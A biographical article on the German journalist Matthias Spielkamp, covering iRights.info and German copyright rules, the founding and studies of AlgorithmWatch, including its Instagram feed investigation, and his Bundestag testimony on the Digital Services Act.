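# Matthias Spielkamp: from journalism and iRights.info to AlgorithmWatch

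## Journalism and the copyright portal iRights.info, to 2016

Matthias Spielkamp is a German journalist in Berlin who writes about digital technology and the law that governs it. He and colleagues founded iRights.info, a website that has explained copyright to the German public since 2005. In 2016 he and colleagues founded AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that researches automated systems and campaigns for rules on their use. AlgorithmWatch works on automated decision-making (ADM), which it understands as the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, together with the rules and institutions around it. In credit scoring, for example, software uses a loan applicant's record of paid and unpaid bills to calculate a number that estimates the chance of repayment. The bank's system may reject every applicant below a certain number, or a clerk may look at the number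 and then decide. ADM covers both cases, as well as the rules on what data may enter the score and the office where an applicant can dispute it.

### Education, reporting and training work

The fullest account of Spielkamp's career up to 2016 is HIIG's *Matthias Spielkamp*, a profile from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, where he was a visiting researcher. It lists two master's degrees, in philosophy from the Free University of Berlin and in journalism from the University of Colorado at Boulder. Stiftung Mercator's *Matthias Spielkamp*, a profile from a German foundation that gave him a fellowship, adds that he also studied politics and economics in Berlin and earned a certificate from Stanford University's Internet Law Program. Neither degree is in law, and Spielkamp worked on copyright as a journalist alongside lawyers. The dates of his degrees and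 any staff jobs before iRights.info remain unclear, as neither HIIG's profile nor re:publica's *Matthias Spielkamp*, a 2014 speaker profile from the Berlin conference on digital society, gives them.

A 2005 booklet on selling music online credits an early, critical article by Spielkamp in the business magazine *brand eins*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, keeps the booklet among its event papers. The article was about digital rights management, the technical locks that limit what buyers can do with a music or film file. Readers brought questions about the same locks to iRights.info.

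According to HIIG, Spielkamp co-authored three books on journalism and copyright. *Matthias Spielkamp*, a profile by Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association that supports whistleblowers, lists their subjects as internet governance, the future of journalism and copyright. HIIG also says he had by then worked for 15 years, since around 2000, as a consultant and trainer with journalists in Germany, South-Eastern Europe, Asia and the Middle East. He conceived and organised the Young Media Summits in Cairo in 2010 and 2011, though HIIG names neither the sponsor nor the participants. re:publica also mentions teaching assignments at several universities, an event series called Groundbreaking Journalism, and his testimony before committees of the German parliament.

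### The copyright portal

For centuries copyright was a matter for authors, publishers and printers, but by 2005 anyone with a home computer could burn a CD, swap songs with strangers or publish a film. Each of these acts raised a legal question that few people could answer. One such question, from *Urheberrecht im Alltag* ("Copyright in Everyday Life"), is why someone may auction a music CD on eBay but not the MP3 files of the same album from a download shop. Djordjevic, Gehring and colleagues (2008) compiled the book from the portal's first three years of articles. In its introduction, Volker Grassmuck, the head of the project, wrote that everyone is free to read statutes and court rulings because they carry no copyright, but that they are too complex for most people to understand.

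Grassmuck, then at the Humboldt University in Berlin, had the idea for the portal. Elevate's *Volker Ralf Grassmuck*, a festival biography, describes him as a media sociologist and activist who had also co-founded Mikro, a Berlin association for media culture. Mikro became the project's legal home. Most of the money for the articles came from the Federal Ministry of Food, Agriculture and Consumer Protection, which fits the site's treatment of copyright as a consumer question. According to Stiftung Mercator, lawyers and journalists founded the organisation behind the portal in 2004, a year before the site went online.

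Spielkamp was one of six editors whom Grassmuck thanked by name, along with Valie Djordjevic, Robert A. Gehring, Till Kreutzer, Oliver Passek and Philipp Otto. Kreutzer brought the legal training. iRights.Lab's *Till Kreutzer, PhD* describes him as a lawyer with a doctorate who co-founded iRights and chairs iRights e.V., the association that now backs the site. "Co-founder" is therefore a fair title for Spielkamp, as long as it does not suggest that he invented the project or led it at the start.

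His later titles are harder to date. RightsCon's *Matthias Spielkamp* (2019), another conference profile, describes him as a long-serving head of the editorial team who had since become publisher, but Otto signed a brochure as head of that team in December 2012. The re:publica profiles list Spielkamp as managing editor in 2014 and 2015 and as publisher in 2016. He therefore became publisher around 2015, but it is unclear when he became managing editor and how he and Otto divided the job.

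The book follows the layout of the website. The editors sorted the material by what people do, with sections on copying for private use, making something of one's own, and reworking what others have made. The articles covered such things as recording songs from the radio, running a school newspaper, putting a city map on a website and turning a tune into a ringtone. Passek and Kreutzer's article on copying music and films shows the usual order. They open with the answer, that people may copy both for private use unless the disc has copy protection. They then give the rule, that copying normally needs the rights holder's consent, and the exception for private copies. Next they cover cases a reader might be unsure about, such as a CD borrowed from a friend, and warn that software follows different rules. A glossary explained the legal terms, and the licence allowed anyone to copy the texts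 and pass them on unaltered, with the author's name.

Spielkamp wrote a chapter on quotation for *Spielregeln im Internet 2* by Djordjevic, Kreutzer and colleagues (2012), a brochure that the portal produced with klicksafe, an EU-backed initiative for internet safety. Section 51 of the German Copyright Act allows quotation without permission to the extent that its particular purpose justifies, but this wording gives bloggers little guidance. Spielkamp starts with the example of a website entitled "The funniest dialogues in literary history", which strings together excerpts from other people's books. The compiler needs permission from every author because the excerpts don't explain anything, even though many people would call them quotations.

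From this he derives rules that a reader can check. A quotation must support the writer's own argument or engage with the quoted work. The writer must mark it, name the source and leave the wording intact, and the source must already have been published with its author's consent. There is no fixed limit on length, so Spielkamp gives examples. Eight quoted pages are too many in a new text of ten pages, but an essay on a poem may print the whole poem. A fan page may show a record cover under the quotation rule only if it discusses the cover itself, not just the music. He also distinguishes law from ethics. The word plagiarism does not occur in German copyright law, and a scholar who restates a colleague's idea in new words without credit commits plagiarism but does not infringe copyright. Whether a quotation is so long that it replaces the original depends on the circumstances, Spielkamp writes,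 so even a careful reader still faces some legal risk.

In 2006 iRights.info won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for quality on the web, in the information category. *Mit „Ehrensenf“, „Küchenradio“ und „eynfach mozart“ in die Endrunde* (2006), a Grimme-Institut press release, lists 22 finalists chosen from more than 1,300 suggestions. The jury then added two more, according to Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2006* (2006), including the news service heise online, a well-established competitor in the same category. By Grassmuck's account, the jury praised the portal for its calm tone and plain language on everyday problems, from CD burning to MP3 downloads. This praise concerns the site's clarity and gives little indication of how many people used it or whether it kept them out of trouble. The award went to the website and so to the whole team, although Stiftung Mercator writes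 that Spielkamp "received" it.

WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, listed the portal in its *IP Outreach in Practice* (2010) as copyright guidance for the general public. The portal far outlasted its first grant. Rogue Scholar's *iRights.info*, an archive of the portal's posts, includes a report of the twentieth-anniversary party in May 2025.

### iRights.Lab and the right to republish

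In 2011 Spielkamp co-founded a second organisation, iRights.Lab, a think tank that works for clients. According to re:publica, as a founding partner he advised public institutions, charities and private companies on online journalism, communication strategy and information security. The German parliament's lobbying register, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists iRights.Lab as a limited company. The portal belongs to a registered association, iRights e.V., whose purpose, according to its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, is to help consumers understand copyright, data protection and digital change. Staff and material moved between the two organisations. Kreutzer chairs the association and also advises on the Lab's legal projects, and the portal announced the Lab's publications.

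Spielkamp's 2015 policy paper on researchers' right to republish their articles, the first in a Lab series, came out of such a commission. open-access.network's *Policy paper on the right of secondary publication* traces it to a study for Thomas Ernst of the University of Duisburg-Essen, who belonged to a working group on digital media in research. The intended readers were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, many of whom had signed contracts giving a publisher exclusive rights and wanted to know whether they could still put their work online for free.

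The Bundestag had passed a reform of the Copyright Act on 27 June 2013. Hartmann and Geschuhn (2014), of the Max Planck Digital Library, explain that the reform was meant to let researchers publish a work again, for instance in a university's online archive, even after signing away exclusive rights. The new section 38(4) took effect on 1 January 2014. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Secondary-Publication Right*, the prevailing view is that it covers only articles published since then.

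In an invented example, a sociologist publishes an article in a German quarterly on 16 March 2015. Her contract gives the publisher exclusive rights and forbids her to post the text anywhere for three years. The left-hand column follows the wording of the statute, which the University of Regensburg's *Checking rights* prints in full.

| Condition in section 38(4) | The sociologist's article |
|---|---|
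| Public money paid for at least half of the research | A federal ministry paid 70 per cent |
| The journal appears at least twice a year | It appears four times a year |
| Twelve months have passed since first publication | The period ends on 16 March 2016 |
| The author posts the accepted manuscript | She uses her final file, with the reviewers' corrections |
| The posting serves no commercial purpose | She chooses her university's free archive |
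| The author names the original source | The first page gives the journal and issue |

She may open the manuscript to the public on 17 March 2016 without asking the publisher. The three-year ban has no effect, because the statute voids any agreement that departs from it to the author's disadvantage. She can upload the file on the day the journal appears if the archive keeps the text closed for the first year and shows only the title and other details. The University of Regensburg recommends this.

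She may not post the publisher's PDF, with its layout and logo. SUB Göttingen's library leaflet *Das Recht auf eine Zweitveröffentlichung* (2015) points out that she also may not reprint the article on paper or attach a Creative Commons licence to it. If she wrote the article with a colleague, she needs the colleague's consent. If the publisher's contract had fallen under foreign law, her right to post the article would be uncertain, since the University of Göttingen notes that legal scholars disagree about how far the German rule reaches.

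The right would not apply if the article appeared in a yearbook, which is published too seldom to qualify, or if public funding were only 40 per cent. The statute requires at least half, although the Regensburg library wrongly puts the threshold at more than half in its summary. The right also does not cover monographs, conference proceedings or volumes in honour of a colleague. This is a serious gap for the humanities scholars whom the paper addressed, because they publish so much of their work in books.

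The law does not help authors post work that is still unpublished, so Spielkamp advises them to negotiate their contracts. In the passage that Regensburg reproduces, he tells the author to decide first what she wants, for example to post the text immediately or after a year. She should then negotiate which exclusive rights the publisher gets, for which uses and for how long. She can strike out the clauses that stand in her way, or attach an addendum that reserves the right to post. He declines to predict how often this succeeds, because it depends on the author's prominence, the cost of producing the book and her negotiating skill. The library adds that the publisher should countersign any addendum, since its validity may otherwise be disputed.

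### The fellowship of 2015–2016

From September 2015 to February 2016 Spielkamp was a fellow of Stiftung Mercator and a visiting researcher at HIIG, which placed him in its work on global constitutionalism and the internet. His research went beyond copyright; Stiftung Mercator describes it as a study of how a debate can strengthen or threaten European cohesion and Europe's ability to act, and of what foundations can contribute. HIIG's profile of him lists no publication from those six months. The only activity it records is an August 2020 workshop on automated tools in personnel departments, which he organised with ten others. By then he had been working on automated decisions at AlgorithmWatch for four years.

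## Founding and running AlgorithmWatch

### Four founders and a manifesto

Spielkamp traces the idea for AlgorithmWatch to a 2014 report by Nicholas Diakopoulos for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Diakopoulos wanted reporters to investigate influential algorithms from the outside, such as by reverse engineering them. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a keynote in which Spielkamp said that such work suits the speed and style of journalism but that newsrooms could hardly afford it. Foundations could pay an organisation to do it instead. Spielkamp's early slides cite Diakopoulos, so he did not make this connection only in hindsight.

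*AlgorithmWatch* (Spielkamp, 2017), a book chapter on the first plans, describes the founders as a journalist, a data journalist, a data scientist and a philosopher. Spielkamp, the journalist, had spent a decade explaining copyright to lay readers. Lorenz Matzat, the data journalist, had founded lokaler.de and worked on interactive applications. Katharina Zweig, a professor at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, was the expert on algorithms, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí was a legal philosopher at LMU Munich. They introduced AlgorithmWatch to the public on 4 May 2016 at the re:publica conference, where Zweig presented their manifesto in *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms* (Zweig, 2016).

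AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* begins by objecting that people affected by automated decision-making (ADM) usually cannot see how the decisions are made. It argues that ADM is never neutral and that its creators, who include others besides the designer, are responsible for its results. It says people must be able to understand ADM so that they can control it democratically. Democratic societies, it adds, have a duty to make this possible through technology, regulation and oversight bodies, and must decide how much of their freedom to hand over to ADM.

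Zweig's slides explain why the founders looked beyond the designer. A researcher develops a method of analysis and computer scientists program it. A data scientist chooses a method, selects from data that companies or institutions have collected, and interprets the result. A company or institution then decides what to do with it. When something goes wrong, each of them can blame someone else. In European AI Fund's *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*, Spielkamp later said that if software detects skin cancer much less reliably in people of colour, the developer has to build a system that does not discriminate, and critics don't have to find out why it does. This is a workable rule for a faulty product, but it doesn't cover a sound one that an authority uses for a bad purpose. Spielkamp made that point himself in the same interview when he said that more accurate face recognition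 may simply make surveillance more effective.

The manifesto uses the term "algorithmic" decision making, which AlgorithmWatch later changed to "automated". The manifesto's definition has six steps, from designing the collection of data to acting automatically on the result. Taken literally, the last step would exclude decisions made by a clerk who reads a credit score. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* was already broader and included systems that predict what people will do. By 2019 the definition explicitly covered software that only supports a decision.

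AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) argues against the term "artificial intelligence" in an introduction that Spielkamp wrote with Brigitte Alfter and Ralph Müller-Eiselt. They considered the term too vague and thought "intelligence" wrongly suggested that machines have a will of their own. The term would also leave out simple scoring rules that can change a person's life. Above all, they wanted to examine the whole arrangement around the software, including why a government bought it. For example, if an office introduces automated fraud checks because it has cut its caseworkers, better data won't settle whether it should have cut them.

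### The company, its money and its leaders

The founders worked without pay at first. The initiative then became a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status, which has shareholders but must spend its money on its public purpose. An older AlgorithmWatch team page lists all four as founders of the initiative but only Matzat and Spielkamp as running the company. This probably explains why AlgorithmWatch wrote, in a press release about a new shareholder, that those two had co-founded it in 2017.

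It is unclear when and why Zweig and Jaume-Palasí left. A third-party notice linked beneath the older team page describes Jaume-Palasí as executive director too, so she may have held that post. Matzat headed research and development until the beginning of 2022, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Lorenz Matzat*. He withdrew from day-to-day business that March but kept his share, while teaching as a visiting professor in Leipzig and working on a journalism platform in Switzerland. Christina Elmer, a professor of digital and data journalism in Dortmund and a former *Spiegel* editor, joined Matzat and Spielkamp as a shareholder.

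When Elmer joined, 25 people worked for the German organisation and three for its Swiss branch. The press release lists six private funders: Bertelsmann Stiftung, Civitates, the European AI Fund, the Open Society Foundations, Schöpflin Stiftung and Stiftung Mercator, which had earlier given Spielkamp a fellowship. Two federal ministries and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency also contributed. AlgorithmWatch took money from a government whose rules and software it criticised, although having many funders made it less dependent on any one of them. Bruns also lists Swiss and EU public bodies and supporting members. In 2025 Spielkamp warned that funding for such groups was coming under political pressure and that they needed more varied sources.

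By October 2026 Matzat was no longer a shareholder. AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* listed Elmer, Angela Müller and Spielkamp, whose title is executive director. HIIG calls him managing director, the usual translation of *Geschäftsführer*. Under German company law, a managing director runs a limited company and signs contracts in its name. The shareholders appoint the managing director and can issue binding instructions. Spielkamp therefore manages the company and is also one of the shareholders who oversee its management.

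Müller, who holds a doctorate in law and specialised in international human rights, sits on the executive board in Berlin and is responsible for the organisation's strategy, especially in policy and investigations. She is also executive director of AlgorithmWatch CH in Zurich, so she leads its daily work, while Spielkamp is its founder and president. Their division of responsibility in Berlin is less clear, because AlgorithmWatch describes her area of responsibility but not his, and it is unclear which decisions he can take alone.

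### The Automating Society reports

In the 2017 chapter, Spielkamp wrote that an early problem for AlgorithmWatch was finding criteria for choosing which systems to watch. Most of the well-known examples, such as software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, came from the United States. The first *Automating Society* report, published in January 2019, was an attempt to find out which systems European authorities and companies were using. Spielkamp was its sole editor, and Alfter coordinated the researchers. They covered the EU institutions and 12 member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

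Local contributors answered the same four questions for each country, covering the public debate, proposals for regulation, oversight bodies, and systems already in use. *When Machines Decide* (2019), a press release from Bertelsmann Stiftung, which co-produced the report, counts more than 60 examples. One was a Finnish company that asked job applicants for access to their email accounts and built personality profiles from the messages.

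Each contributor had about five days, which left no time for investigative research or freedom of information requests, as the editors acknowledged in the introduction. When they doubted whether a system counted as automated decision-making, they usually included it. The result was a first inventory and did not measure how common such systems were.

The Danish chapter shows what the inventory could bring to light. The municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, and two others wanted to find children at risk before the children showed any symptoms. Their model gave families points:

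| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental illness | 3,000 |
| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

If the points simply add up, an unemployed parent who misses one appointment of each kind reaches 1,800, well below the score for mental illness alone. Few people would call such simple addition AI, yet it could lead the authorities to visit a family. After the newspaper *Politiken* reported on the model in 2018, the public reacted strongly. The government still planned to extend it to the whole country, but by December a politician from the governing coalition said the government had shelved the proposal.

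The 2019 report mostly recommended building expertise, so that staff in public offices would understand the systems they bought and supervisory bodies could test those systems for bias. It also called for debate to stick to current or imminent developments. In the press release, Spielkamp called ideas of artificial super-intelligence "practically irrelevant" and drew attention instead to software that predicts human behaviour. He returned to this dispute in a September 2026 essay.

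Spielkamp edited the second edition, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), with Fabio Chiusi, Sarah Fischer and Nicolas Kayser-Bril. Chiusi managed the project and wrote the introduction. According to AlgorithmWatch's programme for the online launch on 28 October 2020, Spielkamp gave an introduction and Chiusi presented the findings. The new edition added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland to the countries covered. Chiusi's conference slides, *Automating Society 2020* (2020), put the team at more than 40 people, including over 30 researchers and journalists from the countries studied. The team combined research with reported stories and comics to reach people who don't read policy papers.

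Chiusi considered Spain's VioGén system one of the few convincingly beneficial cases. Since 2007, police have used it when a woman reports violence by a partner. They ask her a set of questions, for instance about controlling behaviour, and the software turns her answers into a risk level that guides decisions on her protection. Chiusi wrote that the system was far from perfect but had helped protect many women. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, AlgorithmWatch's reported story in the same project, is more guarded and calls the system a work in progress.

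Later cases support that caution. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated low risk in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports another death. Individual cases cannot show how often the software errs, and The Star also reports that the software has reduced repeat attacks overall. But as these deaths illustrate, an average improvement is not enough to judge a system whose ratings officers may follow without much question.

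Chiusi's main findings in 2020 were that ADM had spread rapidly, that face recognition, previously almost absent, was now used in schools, stadiums and airports, and that authorities and companies still disclosed too little. He also pointed to successful resistance. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020, and British students forced their government to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered thousands of exam grades. The recommendations were more specific than in 2019 and included public registers of the systems that authorities use, access to data for independent researchers, and a ban on face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance.

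The finding that most uses put people at risk calls for caution. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Vast increase of algorithmic systems in Europe* bases it on more than 100 examples that the researchers chose rather than sampled at random. The totals alone also do not prove rapid growth. They rose from more than 60 examples in 12 countries to more than 100 in 16, which is an increase from roughly five to six per country, and the second team was looking harder. The evidence for secrecy is stronger, since researchers in every country encountered it. Chiusi noted in his slides that secrecy also makes it difficult to judge the overall effect of ADM.

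### Monitoring Instagram

When companies disclose nothing, researchers can ask users to record what they see. AlgorithmWatch first tried such "data donations" before the 2017 German federal election, with support from state media authorities and *Der Spiegel* as media partner. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that ran searches on set topics every few hours and sent in the results. According to Bruns, results differed very little between participants. But the search terms were generic and the volunteers were not a cross-section of the population, so this is weak evidence of what other people found with their own searches.

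In 2020 AlgorithmWatch applied the method to Instagram, which Facebook then owned. Instagram ranks posts from the accounts users follow by predicted interest instead of showing them all in chronological order. Kayser-Bril coordinated the investigation, according to EDJNet's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril* (2021), and the data journalist Kira Schacht analysed the data. Spielkamp headed the organisation throughout, but the published accounts of the study describe no role for him in its design or analysis.

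Volunteers installed an add-on and each followed three professional users, such as fitness trainers or travel bloggers. The add-on opened their Instagram homepage at regular intervals and recorded the top posts, usually 12 at a time. Google's image recognition software labelled the photos. *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) then compared how often a given kind of picture appeared among the posts the professionals published and among those the add-on recorded. If the ranking favoured no kind of picture, the ratio of the two shares should be close to 1.

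| Posts showing | Share of published posts | Share of posts in volunteers' feeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 244 of 1,831 (13.3%) | 609 of 2,924 (20.8%) | 1.56 |
| Bare-chested men or bodybuilders | 129 of 1,831 (7.0%) | 278 of 2,924 (9.5%) | 1.35 |

*Undress or fail*, the published article by Kayser-Bril, uses a slightly smaller set of posts and gives increases of 54 per cent for women and 28 per cent for men. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 per cent less likely to appear. Facebook replied that the research was "flawed in a number of ways" and that Instagram ranks posts by a user's interests, not by the presence of swimwear. Kayser-Bril countered with a 2015 patent in which Facebook engineers described ranking pictures by their likely appeal to all users and named "state of undress" as a possible factor, though the patent does not prove that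 Instagram used the technique.

The sample was the study's weak point. Only 26 of the 31 volunteers sent any data, and a few of them supplied a large part of it. Schacht's statistical test ruled out chance, but such a test requires independent observations, and the add-on recorded the same 549 posts repeatedly. About a third of the volunteers she examined individually did not show the general pattern, though Kayser-Bril's article calls them "a small minority". He went further in an interview with de Valk, in *AlgorithmWatch maps Instagram's political impact*, saying that a photo of a woman in a bikini was 54 per cent more likely to appear than one of the same woman fully clothed, a comparison the study did not make. The study gives good reason to suspect a preference for bare skin in these feeds, but it cannot separate Instagram's general rules from the volunteers' own tastes.

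The team next turned to politics, working with the broadcaster NOS, the investigative programme Pointer and the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* before the Dutch election of March 2021. *TAMI*, the project record of the funder SIDN fonds, reports that politicians did better with selfies than with images carrying a substantive message. In Germany, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* analysed data from hundreds of volunteers and found that posts by politicians from the far-right AfD appeared much higher in their feeds than posts by politicians from other parties. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* warns that this does not prove favouritism, since AfD politicians may have posted more faces and less text.

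By then Facebook had objected to the add-on. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company asked for a meeting in early May 2021 and said that its terms of service prohibited automated data collection. It also said that the add-on captured posts by people who had never agreed to take part, which it considered a breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter.

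AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers had shared only what Instagram showed them in their own feeds. It said its server deleted other people's data immediately on arrival, as anyone could check in the published source code. That reduces the privacy risk considerably, but the GDPR applies to collecting and deleting data as well as to storing it, so the reply did not settle the legal question, and no court ever examined it. On 13 July 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended the project, which about 1,500 volunteers had joined. It explained that an organisation of its size could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars. It deleted the project's data, but media partners kept anonymised copies.

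The two sides still disagree about whether there was a threat. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms. Bruns's notes on Spielkamp's 2025 keynote mention a cease-and-desist request and a threat of legal action, a stronger claim than AlgorithmWatch made in 2021. The phrase about formal engagement allows either reading, but a small non-profit had good reason to take it seriously. More than 6,000 people signed an open letter supporting AlgorithmWatch, and the organisation used the case to argue for a legal right to platform data in the EU's Digital Services Act.

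### Awards and recent work

AlgorithmWatch received the Theodor Heuss Medal in 2018, the Brandenburg Freedom Award in 2023 and the German Award for Consumer Protection in 2024. In 2019 it was shortlisted for the Grimme Online Award, which iRights.info had won in 2006.

AlgorithmWatch's recent investigations are shorter and often involve partners with technical expertise. Before German state elections in 2024, a team asked AI chatbots about the vote and checked their answers. Microsoft's Copilot then began blocking most such questions, apparently in response. When Mark Zuckerberg announced cuts to moderation and fact-checking at Meta, Facebook's parent company, AlgorithmWatch issued a statement on what the European Commission and member states could do about it.

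In September 2025 Spielkamp presented a new complaint against Google, which AlgorithmWatch had filed jointly with German and European associations of media companies and journalists. It concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Readers who find their answer there may not visit the news site that reported it. The complainants object that Google introduced the summaries without a full assessment of the risks, but they do not oppose the summaries as such.

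## Expert testimony and advisory posts

Spielkamp has investigated companies and public authorities, and has also advised the parliaments that make rules for them. According to AlgorithmWatch, he has testified before committees of the Bundestag, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He also sits on several boards and councils, some of which give him a vote on how an organisation is run, while others are only advisory.

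### How a Bundestag hearing works

A Bundestag committee can hold a public hearing on any subject before it, and the lead committee on a bill must hold one if a quarter of its members demand it. The parliamentary groups propose the guests and the committee invites them. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026), drawn up for a hearing on AI, shows in footnotes which group proposed whom. Its title includes interest representatives as well as experts, and many guests work for lobby groups.

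Spielkamp spoke at the digital committee's hearing on 21 February 2024. The committee sent out questions in advance and published the written answers. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024), nine experts then had five minutes each for an opening statement. Each parliamentary group then had five minutes for both its questions and the answers.

With so little time, some members questioned only experts likely to support them. Maximilian Mordhorst of the pro-business FDP put all his questions to Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry association. Only Anke Domscheit-Berg of the left-wing party Die Linke questioned Spielkamp. It is unclear which group had proposed him.

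The experts' statements are not binding. Experts can give committee members facts and wording to use, but the committee decides whether to amend the bill and then recommends to the full Bundestag how to vote.

### Journalism and copyright, to 2016

According to HIIG, Spielkamp had testified before three Bundestag committees by 2016, on the future of journalism, online journalism and copyright. The dates of the two journalism sessions are unclear. He spoke on copyright on 29 November 2010, before a commission of inquiry on the internet and digital society. On such commissions, members of parliament and outside experts write recommendations rather than handle bills.

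The commission wanted to know how copyright should develop now that anyone could copy and rework digital files. It invited ten guests, and the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 7. Sitzung* (2010) paraphrases their answers. Spielkamp spoke as project leader of iRights.info and as a freelance journalist who lived largely from his own writing. He argued that authors and users were becoming the same people, because users increasingly built on existing works to make their own. He also said that the rules were complicated and that fewer people accepted them. He conceded that new habits caused authors difficulties, but said that authors were also in a weak legal position towards publishers and other companies that market their work, and that a law meant to strengthen them had not changed this.

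He therefore recommended looking at contracts first. He wanted researchers to have a right to republish their articles that no contract could remove. Some objected that researchers were already free to publish wherever they liked. Spielkamp replied that many could not do so without seriously harming themselves. He admitted that small publishers would find it harder to adapt than Springer or Elsevier, which already offered open access.

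Brigitte Zypries, a Social Democrat and former justice minister, asked Spielkamp about a proposal to warn internet users who were about to infringe copyright. He answered that this would only work if someone monitored all internet traffic, and compared it to China's blocking of pages about human rights in Tibet. He also said that a website offering a song without permission does not infringe copyright until somebody downloads the song. That was wrong as a general statement, since German law already treated the unauthorised upload as an infringement. But his main point was right, because a provider cannot warn a user at the right moment without monitoring what the user does.

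Ronald Schild, who ran a subsidiary of the German book trade association, took nearly the opposite view. He thought existing copyright law suited the internet well and that the problem was people ignoring it. He argued that publishers could hardly sell a book that others gave away illegally, and that warnings would educate users without criminalising them. Rolf Schwartmann, a constitutional lawyer, added that the constitution protects intellectual property as much as physical property, and that parliament would have to show a heightened public interest each time it restricted an author's rights.

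These are good arguments against legalising whatever people happen to do, but weak ones against Spielkamp's proposal for researchers, which would give authors more control over their own work and publishers less.

In 2013 the Bundestag adopted a narrower version of that proposal, the right that Spielkamp later wrote his policy paper about. He deserves little credit for this, because the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, had asked for a similar right in 2006. In December 2016 parliament also changed the law on authors' contracts, so that authors who grant exclusive rights for a lump sum may generally use the work elsewhere after ten years. Germany did not introduce the warnings.

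### Automation and platforms

By 2019 Spielkamp had testified before several Bundestag committees on subjects including AI and robotics, according to Dataharvest's conference programme, *Let's see the evidence*. He has also appeared before the European Parliament and the Council of Europe, but the dates are unclear. His colleagues Angela Müller and Pia Sombetzki have testified for AlgorithmWatch too, Müller on the EU's planned AI Act (*Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, 2022) and Sombetzki at the AI hearing in March 2026. The best record of Spielkamp's testimony in this period is the February 2024 transcript on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

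The DSA applies to online services ranging from small forums to marketplaces and social networks. A platform must let users report illegal content and must decide on each report promptly and carefully. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also look for and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections. They must give qualified researchers access to data so that the researchers can check the companies' claims. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual turnover. The European Commission supervises the largest services, and each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) to supervise the others and receive complaints.

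The DSA had applied in full since 17 February 2024, but Germany had not yet passed the law naming its coordinator. The committee was discussing the government's bill, which gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy.

Spielkamp began with AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study, telling the committee that Facebook had made a barely concealed threat to sue the organisation. He said AlgorithmWatch had stopped collecting data because it already had enough to show that Instagram ranked posts by the far-right AfD systematically higher than those of other parties. In 2021, however, AlgorithmWatch had said it stopped because of the risk of a lawsuit. Spielkamp also did not tell the committee about the organisation's warning that the AfD finding did not prove favouritism.

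He mainly asked for more research money than the €300,000 a year the bill provided. Spielkamp said the Instagram study alone had cost about €80,000, and a publicly funded project on YouTube and TikTok, run with partners, about €1.2 million. The annual budget would thus pay for three studies like the Instagram one or a quarter of the larger project. In its written statement, *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschuss für Digitales am 21. Februar 2024* (Sombetzki, 2024), AlgorithmWatch asked for at least €3 million.

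When Domscheit-Berg asked why the money was urgent, Spielkamp talked about chatbots. Before the 2023 elections in Hesse and Bavaria, AlgorithmWatch had questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat and found 30 per cent of its answers wrong or misleading. Two days before the hearing, Spielkamp had asked Google's Gemini about corruption allegations against a politician, and it had invented police searches, an arrest and a resignation. That example shows why researchers would want to test such systems before an election, though one answer to a leading question cannot establish how often Gemini fails.

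Spielkamp also objected to the plans for the Federal Criminal Police Office. Under the DSA, platforms must alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The police expected cases to rise from about 6,000 a year to 720,000 and wanted 450 posts for the work instead of 44. The Bundesnetzagentur was to get about 71 new posts to coordinate enforcement of the whole law. Spielkamp called the police forecast massively exaggerated and said earlier cases had numbered in the low hundreds. The figure of 6,000, which Sombetzki took from the government's bill, is much higher, so Spielkamp may have meant a narrower group of cases. His criticism holds even with the higher figure, because the bill did not explain how the forecast related to the number of services or to past cases. He wanted the law to define more narrowly which crimes platforms must report and which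 data they must hand over.

His other, more modest requests were for measurable standards for how the coordinator handles complaints, and for guidance for volunteers who run small services, such as servers on the social network Mastodon.

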